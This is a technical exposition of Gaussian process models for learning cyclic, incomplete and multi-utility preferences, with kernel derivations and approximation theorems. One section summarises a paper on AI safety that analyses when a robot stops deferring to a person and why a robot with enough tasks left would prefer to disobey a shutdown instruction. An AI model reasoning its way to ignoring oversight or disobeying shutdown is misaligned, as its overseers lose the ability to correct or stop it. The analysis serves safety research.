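Rock-paper-scissors shows what the product features can do. Pahikkala and colleagues describe each player by the probabilities r, p and s of choosing rock, paper and scissors. Against an opponent with probabilities r', p' and s', the player's chance of winning minus the chance of losing is

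(pr' − rp') + (rs' − sr') + (sp' − ps').

Each bracket is one of the product features after the subtraction. A linear base kernel, with the three probabilities themselves as φ, can therefore represent the true relation exactly. In simulated games between players with clear favourites, this kernel predicted far better than a transitive one.

Whether the model can represent the officer's cycle depends on the base kernel. Anna, Ben and Clara lie on a straight line, because each step from Anna to Ben to Clara adds four points for ability and takes away ten for social skills. With a linear base kernel, even one that includes a constant feature, the strength of preference between two items on a line can depend only on how far apart they are along it, so the cycle is impossible. A squared exponential base kernel can represent it. With a rich enough base kernel, the model can come arbitrarily close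 to any continuous skew-symmetric function, under conditions that Waegeman and colleagues and Chau and colleagues state in their theorems.

The journal article *Learning intransitive reciprocal relations with kernel methods* (Pahikkala, Waegeman and colleagues, 2010) gives the full account of the kernel. The idea of describing nontransitive preferences by a skew-symmetric function of two items is older, and Benavoli and Azzimonti trace it to Shafer (1974) and Fishburn (1988). A version of the kernel with a plus sign in place of the minus suits symmetric relations, and biologists have used it to predict which proteins interact. Chau and colleagues state that they did not invent the kernel. Their contribution was to use it in a Gaussian process, which adds a measure of uncertainty, and to look for structure in the preferences it learns.

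### Fitting the model and its cost

Fitting a GPGP is GP classification on pairs, as is fitting the PGP with the preference kernel. In Laplace's approximation, the unknowns are now the strengths of preference for the pairs in the data instead of the utilities of single items, and the matrix K contains their prior covariances under the generalised kernel. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that, with the probit form, their own model needs only a change of kernel.

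The GPGP and the PGP respond differently to the officer's cycle. In this example, both use the simple base kernel from the earlier calculation, which treats the three applicants as unrelated, and the noise from the room temperature example. When the data contain each of the three cyclic answers once, the GPGP gives each answer a 73% chance of recurring. When the data contain each answer twice, the chance rises to 82%. The PGP gives 50% in both cases.

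This flexibility requires more computation. The matrix K has a row and a column for every distinct pair that someone has compared, and n items can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 100 items, the PGP uses a 100 × 100 matrix, which has 10,000 entries. If the data include all 4,950 pairs, K has about 24.5 million entries. The time for exact computation grows with the cube of the number of rows, so it would take roughly 120,000 times as long with K.

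Chau and colleagues reply that people rarely compare every pair and that most real comparison data are very sparse. The usual approximations for large GPs also apply. One summarises the data through a small set of representative inputs, and Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the computation then grows only linearly with the number of comparisons.

When data exist for every pair, the product form of the kernel makes the model faster to fit. The kernel matrix for all ordered pairs is the Kronecker product of the n × n base kernel matrix with itself, so its eigenvalues are products of the base matrix's eigenvalues. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues use this to fit the model in time proportional to n³, without building the large matrix. Their result is for regularised least squares, which fits numerical labels by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the function's norm. They also give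 iterative methods for incomplete data, and report that their algorithms scale to millions of labelled pairs.

The same paper gives some support to training an ordinary classifier on each pair in both orders, a workaround that Chau and colleagues consider questionable. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues prove that, for regularised least squares with the plain product kernel, doubling the data in this way implicitly enforces skew-symmetry, just as the skew-symmetric kernel does. In a GP, however, doubling the data counts every answer as two independent ones, which makes the model too confident. Building skew-symmetry into the kernel avoids this problem.

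### How likely is a cycle before any data?

A model that allows cycles could still assign them a low probability. That probability depends on the base kernel, and we can calculate it exactly for three items.

Start with three unrelated items A, B and C. The variance of g(A, B) is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. The covariance between g(A, B) and g(B, C) is

k(A, B) k(B, C) − k(A, C) k(B, B) = 0 × 0 − 0 × 1 = 0,

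and the other covariances are zero for the same reason. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the three preferences behave like three coin tosses. A cycle therefore has a prior probability of 1/4. Learning that A beats B and B beats C tells the model nothing about A and C. It still gives A a 50% chance of being preferred to C.

Here the cycle is in the preference function itself. A person who assigns equal utility to three items and answers at random produces cycles just as often, but the same cycle would usually not reappear if that person were asked again.

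With unrelated items, A's strength against B is also uncorrelated with A's strength against C. *The Network HHD* (2020), a paper on cyclic competition in tournaments, shows why this favours cycles. It proves that the more a competitor's performance depends on the opponent, the more cyclic the tournament is on average.

Now describe the items by one feature, and place A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. Use a squared exponential base kernel with a lengthscale of 1. The covariance between neighbours is k(A, B) = k(B, C) = e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, and between the two ends it is k(A, C) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.14. The variance of g(A, B) is then 1 − 0.61² ≈ 0.63, and the covariance between g(A, B) and g(B, C) is 0.61 × 0.61 − 0.14 × 1 ≈ 0.23. The full set is:

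| | g(A, B) | g(B, C) | g(C, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(A, B) | 0.63 | 0.23 | −0.52 |
| g(B, C) | 0.23 | 0.63 | −0.52 |
| g(C, A) | −0.52 | −0.52 | 0.98 |

In a cycle, all three quantities have the same sign. For three jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, the probability that all are positive is

1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁ + arcsin ρ₂ + arcsin ρ₃) / 4π,

where the ρ are the three correlations. Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations gives correlations of 0.37, −0.67 and −0.67, and the formula gives 3.9%. A cycle can run in either direction, so its total probability is 7.8%.

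The probability that A beats B and B beats C is 1/4 + arcsin(0.37)/2π, or 31%. Of those 31 percentage points, 3.9 are cases where C also beats A. So given that A beats B and B beats C, the model assigns a probability of 87% to A beating C, although it has no rule of transitivity. The probability is lower when the linking item does not lie between the other two. If A beats C and C beats B, the model assigns a probability of 71% to A beating B.

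The lengthscale controls how strong this soft transitivity is:

| Model | Prior probability of a cycle | Probability of A over C, given A over B and B over C |
|---|---|---|
| GPGP, unrelated items | 25% | 50% |
| GPGP, lengthscale 0.5 | 21% | 59% |
| GPGP, lengthscale 1 | 8% | 87% |
| GPGP, lengthscale 2 | 1% | 98% |
| PGP, any base kernel | 0% | 100% |

Chau and colleagues fit the lengthscale to the data, so the data also influence how transitive preferences tend to be under the model's prior. A model that doesn't assume a utility can therefore keep some of what the PGP gains by assuming one. The two models become more similar as preferences become smoother.

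However, the lengthscale also determines how quickly preferences can change from one item to the next. If someone's utility for room temperature has several narrow peaks, a GPGP needs a short lengthscale to fit them, which makes cycles more likely. The PGP doesn't have this problem because it excludes cycles at every lengthscale.

### One model that weighs both views

Adding a constant to the base kernel removes this conflict. Replace k with k + c, where c is positive, and multiply out the generalised kernel:

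[k(u, v) + c] [k(u', v') + c] − [k(u, v') + c] [k(u', v) + c]

= k(u, v) k(u', v') − k(u, v') k(u', v) + c [k(u, v) + k(u', v') − k(u, v') − k(u', v)].

The two c² terms cancel. What remains is the original generalised kernel plus c times the preference kernel. Adding two kernels corresponds to adding two independent Gaussian processes, so the new model is

g(x, y) = √c (f(x) − f(y)) + h(x, y),

where f is a utility with the base kernel k, as in the PGP, and h is a general skew-symmetric function, as in the GPGP. A large c makes the utility dominate, and c = 0 gives back the original GPGP.

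For three unrelated items, c = 1 lowers the prior probability of a cycle from 25% to 9%. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C then raises the probability that A beats C from 50% to 78%. With c = 10, the figures are 1% and 96%. Smoothness does not link unrelated items, so this transitivity comes entirely from the utility. The probability of a cycle never reaches zero, so enough consistent cyclic answers can still lead the model to predict one.

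The constant has this effect because adding c to the kernel gives every item an extra feature that always equals √c. When the model multiplies the features of two items, multiplying one item's features by the other's constant gives terms that depend on only one item. The subtraction turns these terms into differences such as √c φ(u) − √c φ(u'), which are exactly the features of a utility model.

A modeller who is unsure whether preferences are transitive can treat transitivity as a matter of degree and choose c in the same way as the lengthscale. The fitted value would be only a rough guide to how transitive someone's preferences are, because h can also contain transitive preferences, so a small c does not prove that cycles exist.

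The same algebra explains the effect of the lengthscale. For similar items, a squared exponential kernel k is close to 1, so k − 1 is small. Writing k as 1 + (k − 1) and applying the expansion with c = 1 shows that the generalised kernel equals the preference kernel plus products of two terms of the form k − 1. When all items are within a small fraction of a lengthscale of each other, these products are negligible, and the GPGP behaves almost exactly like a PGP.

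*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using game theory. It studies skew-symmetric functions that measure one agent's advantage over another. If such a function is linear in the agents' traits, competition is perfectly transitive. A smooth function is nearly linear when the traits differ only slightly, so competition among similar agents is highly transitive on average. This suggests that preference cycles should be rarer among close variants of one product than among products that differ in many ways.

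### A utility as the simplest case

Chau and colleagues also use the GPGP to find out what kind of structure lies behind a set of preferences. Put the values g(xᵢ, xⱼ) for all pairs into a matrix G. If they come from a utility, then

G = f1ᵀ − 1fᵀ,

where f lists the items' utilities and 1 is a column of ones. Every column of G is a combination of just two vectors, f and 1, so G has rank two.

For items that vary continuously, an operator plays the role of the matrix. Each g in the kernel's function space corresponds to a skew-symmetric operator S, a linear map from the base kernel's function space to itself, for which

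⟨k(·, x), S k(·, x')⟩ = g(x, x').

A utility f corresponds to S = f ⊗ e − e ⊗ f, where e is the constant function 1. When the items vary continuously, the function space of the squared exponential kernel contains no constant function except zero, so a GPGP with that base kernel can approximate a utility but never match one exactly. Adding a constant c to the base kernel fixes this by putting e into the space.

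The eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs, iλ and −iλ, so its rank is always even and the matrix splits into two-dimensional pieces. Each piece assigns every item two coordinates, a(x) and b(x), and contributes

a(x) b(y) − b(x) a(y)

to the preference between x and y. Geometrically, this is the area of the parallelogram spanned by the two items' points, with a sign that depends on which point comes first going anticlockwise. If b is 1 for every item, the points lie on a straight line and the expression reduces to a(x) − a(y), which is a utility difference. If three points are spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin, each one beats the next, and the result is a cycle.

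Rank two is therefore necessary for a utility but not sufficient, because the officer's cycle also has rank two. The other requirement is that the column of ones is a combination of the columns of G. For three items, this requirement is met exactly when the preferences pass the test for rankability.

Other researchers work with the matrix directly. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) models comparisons with a skew-symmetric matrix of approximately low rank. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two-dimensional pieces to score a language model's answers.

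### Finding groups of comparable items

Higher ranks can reflect something other than cycles. Online shops often infer preferences from what people search for, and their products may belong to categories that nobody would compare directly. Chau and colleagues model this with clusters of comparable items. Each cluster has its own utility, and there is no preference between items in different clusters. Two laptops and two tents, with invented strengths, might give this matrix:

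| | Laptop 1 | Laptop 2 | Tent 1 | Tent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tent 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

There are no cycles here, but no single utility fits either. A utility would have to make tent 1 equal to both laptops, although laptop 1 is better than laptop 2. Each cluster contributes a piece of rank two, so L clusters give a matrix of rank 2L:

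G = Σ (fₗ1ₗᵀ − 1ₗfₗᵀ),

where the sum runs over the clusters, fₗ holds the utilities of cluster l, and 1ₗ is 1 for the items in that cluster and 0 for all others.

A zero in the matrix means that the model predicts 50%, which happens both when two items are equally good and when they are incomparable. We can only tell these cases apart from a pattern across several items, as when tent 1 appears to tie with two laptops that don't tie with each other. Similarly, the admissions officer could not place a gifted violinist above or below Anna, with or without her extra prize.

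To recover the clusters, Chau and colleagues first fit a GPGP and use it to fill in the whole matrix, including pairs nobody has compared. They then compute the 2L singular vectors that account for most of the matrix and use them to give each item 2L coordinates. Without noise, the items in each cluster would lie in their own plane, at right angles to the others. Finally, they group the items by their coordinates using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The user has to supply the number of clusters.

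They tested this on simulated matches between 30 players with five features each, in two or three clusters. Matches within a cluster followed that cluster's utility, and a coin toss decided matches between clusters. One rival method computed singular vectors from the observed results without a GP. Another looked for a single ranking, discarded the matches that seemed incomparable, and then clustered the rest.

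On average, the GPGP put more players in the right cluster than the other two methods. Its advantage over the direct method disappeared when most pairs had played, because the matrix then had few gaps for the model to fill. The method that started from a single ranking did poorly throughout because it used that ranking to keep or discard matches, and the players had no true single ranking.

The players' features may account for some of the GPGP's advantage, since the direct method used only the match results. In a closely related simulation in the same paper, the average of every feature differed by one standard deviation between neighbouring groups. With that spacing and two equal groups, an ideal rule could place about 87% of players correctly from their features alone. Chau and colleagues did not include a method that clustered players only by features, so their test doesn't show how much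 the learned preferences added.

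## Several utilities and incomparable options: the view that cycles should be explained

The PGP and the GPGP learn from answers that name a winner. If the admissions officer cannot rank two applicants, the officer still has to name one, and both models treat that answer as a real preference. On the third view, which Benavoli and Azzimonti defend, many cycles arise from these forced choices, when a person's utilities conflict.

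Doubts about whether people can rank every pair of options go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who questioned the assumption in 1947, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the assumption in 1962. In 2002, Efe Ok represented incomplete preferences by a set of utilities, where one option is clearly preferred to another only if all the utilities agree.

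### How two utilities produce a cycle

Suppose a person has utilities u₁, …, u_d. Option x Pareto-dominates option y if uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every i. If x is higher on some utilities and y is higher on others, the two options are incomparable. Incomparability only matters when the person has no fixed way of weighing the utilities against each other. Someone who always adds them up has a single utility, the total, which the PGP already covers.

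The officer's two utilities are the scores for ability and social skills. Anna scores 60 for ability and 80 for social skills, Ben 64 and 70, and Clara 68 and 60. A fourth invented applicant, David, scores 58 and 65. The table compares the officer's answers when "incomparable" is allowed with those under the old rule, which ignores ability gaps of five points or less.

| Pair | "Incomparable" allowed | Forced choice | Deciding utility |
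|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben | incomparable | Anna | social skills |
| Ben, Clara | incomparable | Ben | social skills |
| Anna, Clara | incomparable | Clara | ability |
| Anna, David | Anna | Anna | social skills |
| Ben, David | Ben | Ben | ability |
| Clara, David | incomparable | Clara | ability |

The cycle in the third column appears because the deciding utility changes from pair to pair. In the second column the officer expresses only two preferences, both over David, and no cycle is possible. Dominance is transitive, because if x is better than y on every utility and y is better than z on every utility, then x is better than z on every utility.

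Anna and David are both incomparable with Clara, but Anna is better than David on both scores, so incomparability isn't a tie, as in the example of the gifted violinist.

This account can be tested. Suppose a person never picks a dominated option and, when forced to choose, picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If A dominated B and B dominated C, then A would also dominate C, and the person would not have picked C over A. The same argument applies to any two pairs in the cycle, so at least two of the three pairs must be incomparable. If we repeat the questions and allow the person to decline, they should decline at least two of them.

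### Choosing more than one option

People often choose from more than two options, and a shortlist lets them avoid a forced choice. A choice function C takes any set of options A and returns a non-empty subset C(A), the options the person is willing to choose. When C(A) contains two options, economists traditionally infer that the person finds them equally good. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) instead infer that the two are incomparable. They give two possible reasons: a laptop buyer may care about both speed and weight, or may not yet know whether the laptop is for simulations or office work. They model both cases with several utilities.

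In this reading, C(A) contains every option that no other option in A dominates. A theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin, which Benavoli and Azzimonti state for finite sets, identifies the choice functions that some collection of utilities can explain in this way. They are exactly those that meet three conditions:

- **Chernoff**: an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any smaller set that contains it.
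- **Expansion**: an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from their union.
- **Aizerman**: removing rejected options never adds anything to the shortlist.

The officer's forced choices fail the first condition. Whichever applicant the officer picks from Anna, Ben and Clara together must also be a possible choice in each pair that includes that applicant. But each of the three loses outright to one of the others, so these choices can't be represented by any number of utilities.

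People may also shortlist by a stricter rule, taking only the options that are best on at least one utility. From Anna, Ben and Clara, this rule picks Anna for social skills and Clara for ability. It leaves out Ben, although nobody dominates him. Ben would be shortlisted in a pair with Anna and in a pair with Clara, so leaving him out of the three violates Expansion. Moulin called such choices pseudo-rational, and they need to satisfy only the other two conditions. The two rules always agree on pairs.

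### The ChoiceGP model

ChoiceGP, the model of Benavoli and colleagues, learns the utilities from observed shortlists. It puts an independent GP on each of the d utilities, each with its own base kernel. The likelihood extends the probit form to several utilities. For a pair of options,

p(x ≻ y) = Φ((u₁(x) − u₁(y)) / σ) × … × Φ((u_d(x) − u_d(y)) / σ),

p(x and y incomparable) = 1 − p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x).

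For a larger set, the likelihood is a product of two kinds of factor. Each pair of chosen options contributes the probability that the two are incomparable. The person doesn't have to say which chosen option beats a rejected option v, so v contributes the probability that at least one does, which is 1 − ∏ₒ (1 − p(o ≻ v)), where o ranges over the chosen options.

Suppose the officer shortlists Anna and Clara and rejects David. If the utilities are the scores themselves and σ is 10 points, Anna and Clara are incomparable with probability 0.77. Anna beats David with probability 0.54 and Clara beats him with probability 0.26, so at least one of them beats him with probability 1 − 0.46 × 0.74 = 0.66. The likelihood of this shortlist is 0.77 × 0.66, or about 0.51.

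The posterior is not Gaussian, nor is it a skew Gaussian process, as the PGP's is. Exchanging u₁ and u₂ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior has mirror-image peaks. Laplace's approximation then breaks down, because the curvature it relies on can have the wrong sign. Benavoli and colleagues instead use variational inference, which searches a family of Gaussians for the one closest to the posterior and ends up fitting one of the peaks. The fitted utilities have no labels, so an analyst has to inspect them to work out that one resembles ability.

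The model needs d matrices, each with one row and one column per item. With three utilities, these matrices have three times as many entries in total as a PGP needs, but far fewer than a GPGP needs with data on every pair.

Learning is harder from larger sets of options, because a larger set leaves more doubt about which chosen option beat each rejected one. In a test with two known utilities, the estimates were less precise for sets of five options than for sets of three, but they improved when the number of observed sets rose from 50 to 150.

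### Choosing the number of utilities

An analyst rarely knows how many utilities a person has. Benavoli and colleagues fit the model with one utility, then two, then three, and stop when its predictions of left-out choices no longer improve. They score these predictions by summing the log probability that the model assigns to each observed choice after learning from all the others.

Calculating this directly would mean refitting the model once for every choice. The method instead draws samples of the utilities from the full posterior and reweights them. To imitate leaving out a choice, it weights each sample by 1 divided by the probability the sample gives to that choice, which cancels the choice's influence. A few samples can receive enormous weights, so the method smooths the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution to them (this is unrelated to Pareto dominance).

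In the test with two true utilities, 50 sets of three options gave these scores, where higher is better:

| Utilities in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −882 |
| 2 | −34 |
| 3 | −42 |
| 4 | −50 |

The method also recovered the correct number of utilities, three, in all five repetitions on each of five datasets from engineering and science. On one dataset the scores were close, at −138 for two utilities and −136 for three.

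These results show that the method can count utilities when choices follow the dominance rule. They are little evidence of whether people's choices follow it, because Benavoli and colleagues generated the choices in all five datasets from three measured outputs, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of a 3D-printed part. The poor score for a single utility also isn't evidence against single utilities in general. With d = 1, the two probabilities in the formula add up to one, so the model gives zero probability to two options being incomparable, and therefore to any shortlist of two. A fairer comparison would be with Luce's model, in which a person with one utility declines to choose when the difference is too small to notice.

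### The argument from AI safety

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that systems that learn what people want should allow for incomparable options. They study a game between a person and a robot that tries to maximise the person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

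If the person never errs, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives, because the person always picks the better outcome. If the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain of the person's utility, deferring is never the best option, because the robot would do better to choose for itself. A robot that is uncertain about the utility may still gain by deferring. Their first conclusion is that such systems must represent their own uncertainty.

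Their second conclusion concerns forced choices. Suppose a person has two utilities and, when forced to compare incomparable options, weighs them as w u₁ + (1 − w) u₂. The weight w varies randomly around an average t each time. If the variation is small, the robot sees choices with probability

p(x ≻ y) ≈ Φ((v(x) − v(y)) / (τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where v = t u₁ + (1 − t) u₂, Δᵢ = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y), and τ measures how much the weight varies. This looks like the answer of a person with one utility v who makes mistakes, particularly when the two utilities pull in opposite directions. A robot that is certain of the utilities would then stop deferring to someone who has made no mistake at all. If the person can answer "incomparable", deferring to a rational person is never dominated. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of aligning language models, which makes annotators pick one of two answers,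 is flawed from the start.

The repair is weaker than the original guarantee because "never dominated" doesn't mean "best", and when the robot's options are incomparable, the theory doesn't specify which one it should take. The harm also depends on the robot having no uncertainty, which their first conclusion already rules out.

Their mechanism doesn't explain the officer's cycle either. The formula gives x more than a 50% chance exactly when v(x) > v(y), so a person's majority choice in each pair always follows the single utility v. For Anna, Ben and Clara, any weight on ability below 5/7 ranks Anna first and Clara last, and any weight above 5/7 reverses the order. If the officer draws a fresh weight for each of the three questions, the answers form a cycle at most a quarter of the time, and over many repetitions the majority choices settle into a ranking. A stable cycle needs a rule that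 depends on which pair is being compared, like the five-point rule.

The third conclusion is about instructions to shut down. The ordinary utilities in their analysis are Archimedean, which means that enough small gains outweigh any large one. If obeying a shutdown instruction earns a fixed bonus, a robot with enough tasks left will prefer to disobey. An infinite bonus would make the value of the tasks negligible, so the robot could no longer tell a good action from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic preference, which compares two actions on obedience first and considers the task only if they are equally obedient. They leave open how to build this into a real system.

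Such a preference can't produce the officer's cycle. An officer who used social skills only to break exact ties in ability would rank Clara first, then Ben, Anna and David.

### Testing the explanation

The first difficulty is finding suitable data. If every answer names a single winner, the likelihood of ChoiceGP splits into d separate parts, each identical to the likelihood of a PGP. The data then bear on every utility in the same way, so they cannot reveal any differences between the utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti met this problem in data on how travellers between Montreal and Toronto chose among train, plane, bus and car. Each traveller had picked one, so the choice model was equivalent to a model with a single utility. Most comparison data also name a single winner in each answer. Benavoli and colleagues found that ChoiceGP predicted better than the PGP and the GPGP in most of their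 tests, but in those tests it was trained on answers that allowed incomparability.

Some evidence from people supports the view. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* describes a 2022 experiment in which people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their choices and deferrals better than standard rational choice. The gain in consistency alone would be weak evidence, because a person with one utility would also become more consistent by deferring choices between options of nearly equal utility.

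The earlier example of laptops and tents suggests a better test, which would separate conflict from closeness. Suppose a person firmly prefers laptop 1 to laptop 2 and tent 1 to tent 2, but declines to compare any laptop with any tent. In Luce's model, each firm preference requires a utility gap larger than the threshold δ, so the two gaps add up to more than 2δ. But if the person can't separate laptop 1 from tent 2, or tent 1 from laptop 2, then u(laptop 1) − u(tent 2) and u(tent 1) − u(laptop 2) are each at most δ. These two differences add up to at most 2δ, but their sum equals the sum of the two gaps, which is a contradiction. Two utilities can fit the pattern, for example if all laptops score higher than all tents on one utility and lower on the other.

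An "incomparable" answer also differs from uncertainty in a model's predictions. A prediction about which of two tents someone prefers may be uncertain because the model has little data, and more comparisons will reduce that uncertainty. The model may also come to predict with certainty that the person finds a laptop and a tent incomparable, in which case more data will not show that they prefer one.

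If the officer can answer "incomparable" and still insists on Anna over Ben, Ben over Clara and Clara over Anna, no set of utilities can represent those answers through dominance. ChoiceGP must then treat the cycle as noise, as the PGP does, while the GPGP can learn it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a paper on choice under uncertainty, reports that incomplete and nontransitive preferences appear together in its data. Theories with several utilities usually give up completeness and keep transitivity, while theories of nontransitive choice do the reverse. Economists have shown that a theory can coherently give up both, but according to the paper, nobody has yet tested such a theory against data.

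Adding utilities also makes a model less likely to rank one option above another. Before any data, ChoiceGP's utilities are independent and each is equally likely to be higher for either of two options, so the chance that all d utilities rank the two options the same way is 2^(1−d). The table also gives the average number of undominated options among ten unrelated ones, ignoring noise in the answers.

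| Utilities | Chance of a firm preference between two options | Undominated options out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 6% | 8.1 |

Data can correct a model that has more utilities than it needs. When Benavoli and colleagues fitted two utilities to choices that came from one, the two learned functions coincided, and the model became as decisive as a PGP. But if a person has five independent criteria, a correct model will usually return most of the options. An officer with one place to offer would still need another rule for choosing from the shortlist, and if that rule depends on which two options are being compared, the choices can form a cycle again.

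## What universal approximation guarantees and what it does not

Of the three models, only the GPGP can learn a stable cycle. Chau and colleagues say it has a strong theoretical justification, meaning that its kernel is universal. Functions in the kernel's space can come arbitrarily close to any preference function in a very broad class. The PGP lacks this property. However, universality only concerns what a model can represent, and the model may still fail to learn it.

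### The theorem for compact spaces

Waegeman and colleagues proved the earlier version of the result. Suppose that the items form a compact metric space and that the base kernel is continuous and universal, meaning that functions in its space come arbitrarily close to any continuous function of a single item. Then for every continuous skew-symmetric function t and every ε > 0, the space of the generalised kernel contains a function h with

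|t(x, y) − h(x, y)| ≤ ε for every pair of items x and y.

A metric space is a set with a distance between its members, which lets us define continuity. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The set of temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees, endpoints included, is compact, but the set of temperatures from 10 degrees upwards is not. Every finite set of items is compact. If t is continuous, a slight change to either item changes the strength of the preference only slightly.

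The condition on the base kernel excludes the linear kernel, which could not represent the officer's cycle. *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) lists the squared exponential kernel, under the name "Gaussian kernel", among the kernels that meet this condition. The bound holds for the worst pair, so it is stronger than a bound on the average error.

The proof has two steps. Start by ignoring skew-symmetry and look for any function u of ordered pairs that is close to t. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about continuous functions, sums of products a(x)b(y) come arbitrarily close to t, and a universal base kernel can approximate each a and b. Then antisymmetrise u:

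h(x, y) = ½ [u(x, y) − u(y, x)].

Antisymmetrising u to get h turns each product of base kernels in u into half of a generalised kernel, so h is in the right space. The worst-case error of h is also no larger than that of u. Since t is skew-symmetric, the error of h at (x, y) is half the difference between u's errors at (x, y) and (y, x), so it can't exceed ε in size if neither of those does. Suppose the true strength of the officer's preference for Anna over Ben is 1, and u gives 1.1 for Anna against Ben and −0.7 for Ben against Anna, which are errors of 0.1 and 0.3. Antisymmetrising gives 0.9, an error of −0.1.

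### The matching result for utilities

*Spectral Analysis of Symmetric and Anti-Symmetric Pairwise Kernels* (Pahikkala, Viljanen and colleagues, 2018) showed that the second step works for any kernel on pairs. If a kernel can approximate some set of functions, its antisymmetrised version can approximate those functions once they are antisymmetrised. The PGP's preference kernel is covered by applying this result to a kernel that depends only on the first item of each pair. If the base kernel is universal on a compact space, the preference kernel can approximate f(x) − f(y) for every continuous utility f.

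It can't approximate anything else. Every function in its space sums to zero around any three items. If such a function is within ε of g on all three pairs, then

|g(x, y) + g(y, z) + g(z, x)| ≤ 3ε.

For a cycle in which each applicant beats the next with g = 1, the left side is 3, so the error on some pair is at least 1, and no utility does better than a three-way tie. For the transitive pattern in which Anna beats Ben, Ben beats Clara and Anna beats Clara, all with g = 1, the left side is 1, so the error on some pair is at least 1/3. Neither more data nor a different base kernel can bring the errors below these bounds.

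### Unbounded domains

Some features, such as price, have no natural upper limit. Chau and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to locally compact Hausdorff spaces. In such a space, every item has a compact neighbourhood, and any two different items have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Examples include ordinary space of any finite dimension and an infinite list of unrelated items.

In exchange, the preference function g must vanish at infinity, which means that for every ε > 0 the pairs with |g| ≥ ε all lie within some compact set. The base kernel must be c₀-universal, meaning its functions come arbitrarily close to every continuous function of one item that vanishes at infinity. The generalised kernel can then approximate every continuous skew-symmetric function that vanishes at infinity, again with a bound on the error for the worst pair.

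The proof draws on *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010), which connects universality with a kernel's ability to distinguish measures. The paper also notes that the two notions of universality coincide on a compact space, where every continuous function vanishes at infinity. The theorem of Waegeman and colleagues is therefore a special case.

Chau and colleagues' theorem covers only continuous skew-symmetric functions that vanish at infinity, although they summarise it as covering any bounded continuous skew-symmetric function. On an unbounded domain, this excludes f(x) − f(y) for every non-constant utility f. Suppose two items a and b have f(a) ≠ f(b), and let a third item x move off to infinity. The pairs (a, x) and (b, x) eventually leave every compact set, so if f(x) − f(y) vanished at infinity, f(a) − f(x) and f(b) − f(x) would both tend to zero.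 But their difference is always f(a) − f(b), which isn't zero. The same argument shows that any approximation that vanishes at infinity must have an error of at least |f(a) − f(b)|/2 somewhere.

So the theorem does not cover a preference for the cheaper of two laptops at every possible price. If one laptop costs far more than any in the data, a GPGP with a squared exponential base kernel will predict a probability close to 50% that the cheaper one is preferred.

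*Universalities of Reproducing Kernels Revisited* (2013) shows that a c₀-universal kernel is also universal on every compact subset. For laptops costing between 0 and 5,000 dollars, the theorem for compact spaces therefore covers every continuous utility. The restriction to functions that vanish at infinity matters mainly for predictions far outside the data.

Adding a constant to the base kernel turns the GPGP into a mixture of both models, which can approximate any continuous utility over the whole domain if that utility levels off to a single value far away. The mixture still can't approximate, over the whole domain, a utility that keeps falling as the price rises.

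### Jumps and close calls

The officer's five-point rule is not continuous. If an applicant has better social skills than a rival but less ability, the officer prefers the applicant when the ability gap is exactly five points and the rival when it is 5.01. If g jumps from 1 to −1 there, any continuous function has almost the same value just on either side of the jump, so it is wrong by about 1 or more on at least one side. Waegeman and colleagues say that discontinuous relations need separate treatment. A continuous function can still match the officer's preferences among Anna, Ben and Clara alone, because every function on a finite set is continuous.

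Large errors near a jump can be confined to a small region. *Vector valued reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces and universality* (2008) proves that, within a wide class that includes the squared exponential, a kernel is universal exactly when its functions can approximate any function with a finite mean square to arbitrarily small average error, whatever the probability distribution of the inputs. This includes discontinuous functions. Antisymmetrising preserves this guarantee if both orders of a pair are equally likely. The GPGP can therefore approximate the five-point rule with large errors only in a thin band around a gap of five points.

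Even when g is continuous, an approximation within ε is certain to have the right direction only where |g| is larger than ε, so it can get weak preferences wrong. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with g = 0.1, meaning the preferred item in each pair wins 52.5% of the time. A function with h(A, B) = 0.05, h(B, C) = 0.05 and h(C, A) = −0.1 is within 0.2 of the truth on every pair, but it ranks A first and C last, so the cycle is lost. If the three items are instead equally good, a function with h(A, B) = h(B, C) = h(C, A) = 0.1 is within 0.1 of the truth but contains a false cycle.

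For a finite set of items without ties, choosing ε below the smallest |g| between distinct items prevents both errors. If items vary continuously, no ε is small enough, because g is continuous and g(x, x) = 0, so g approaches 0 as two items become identical.

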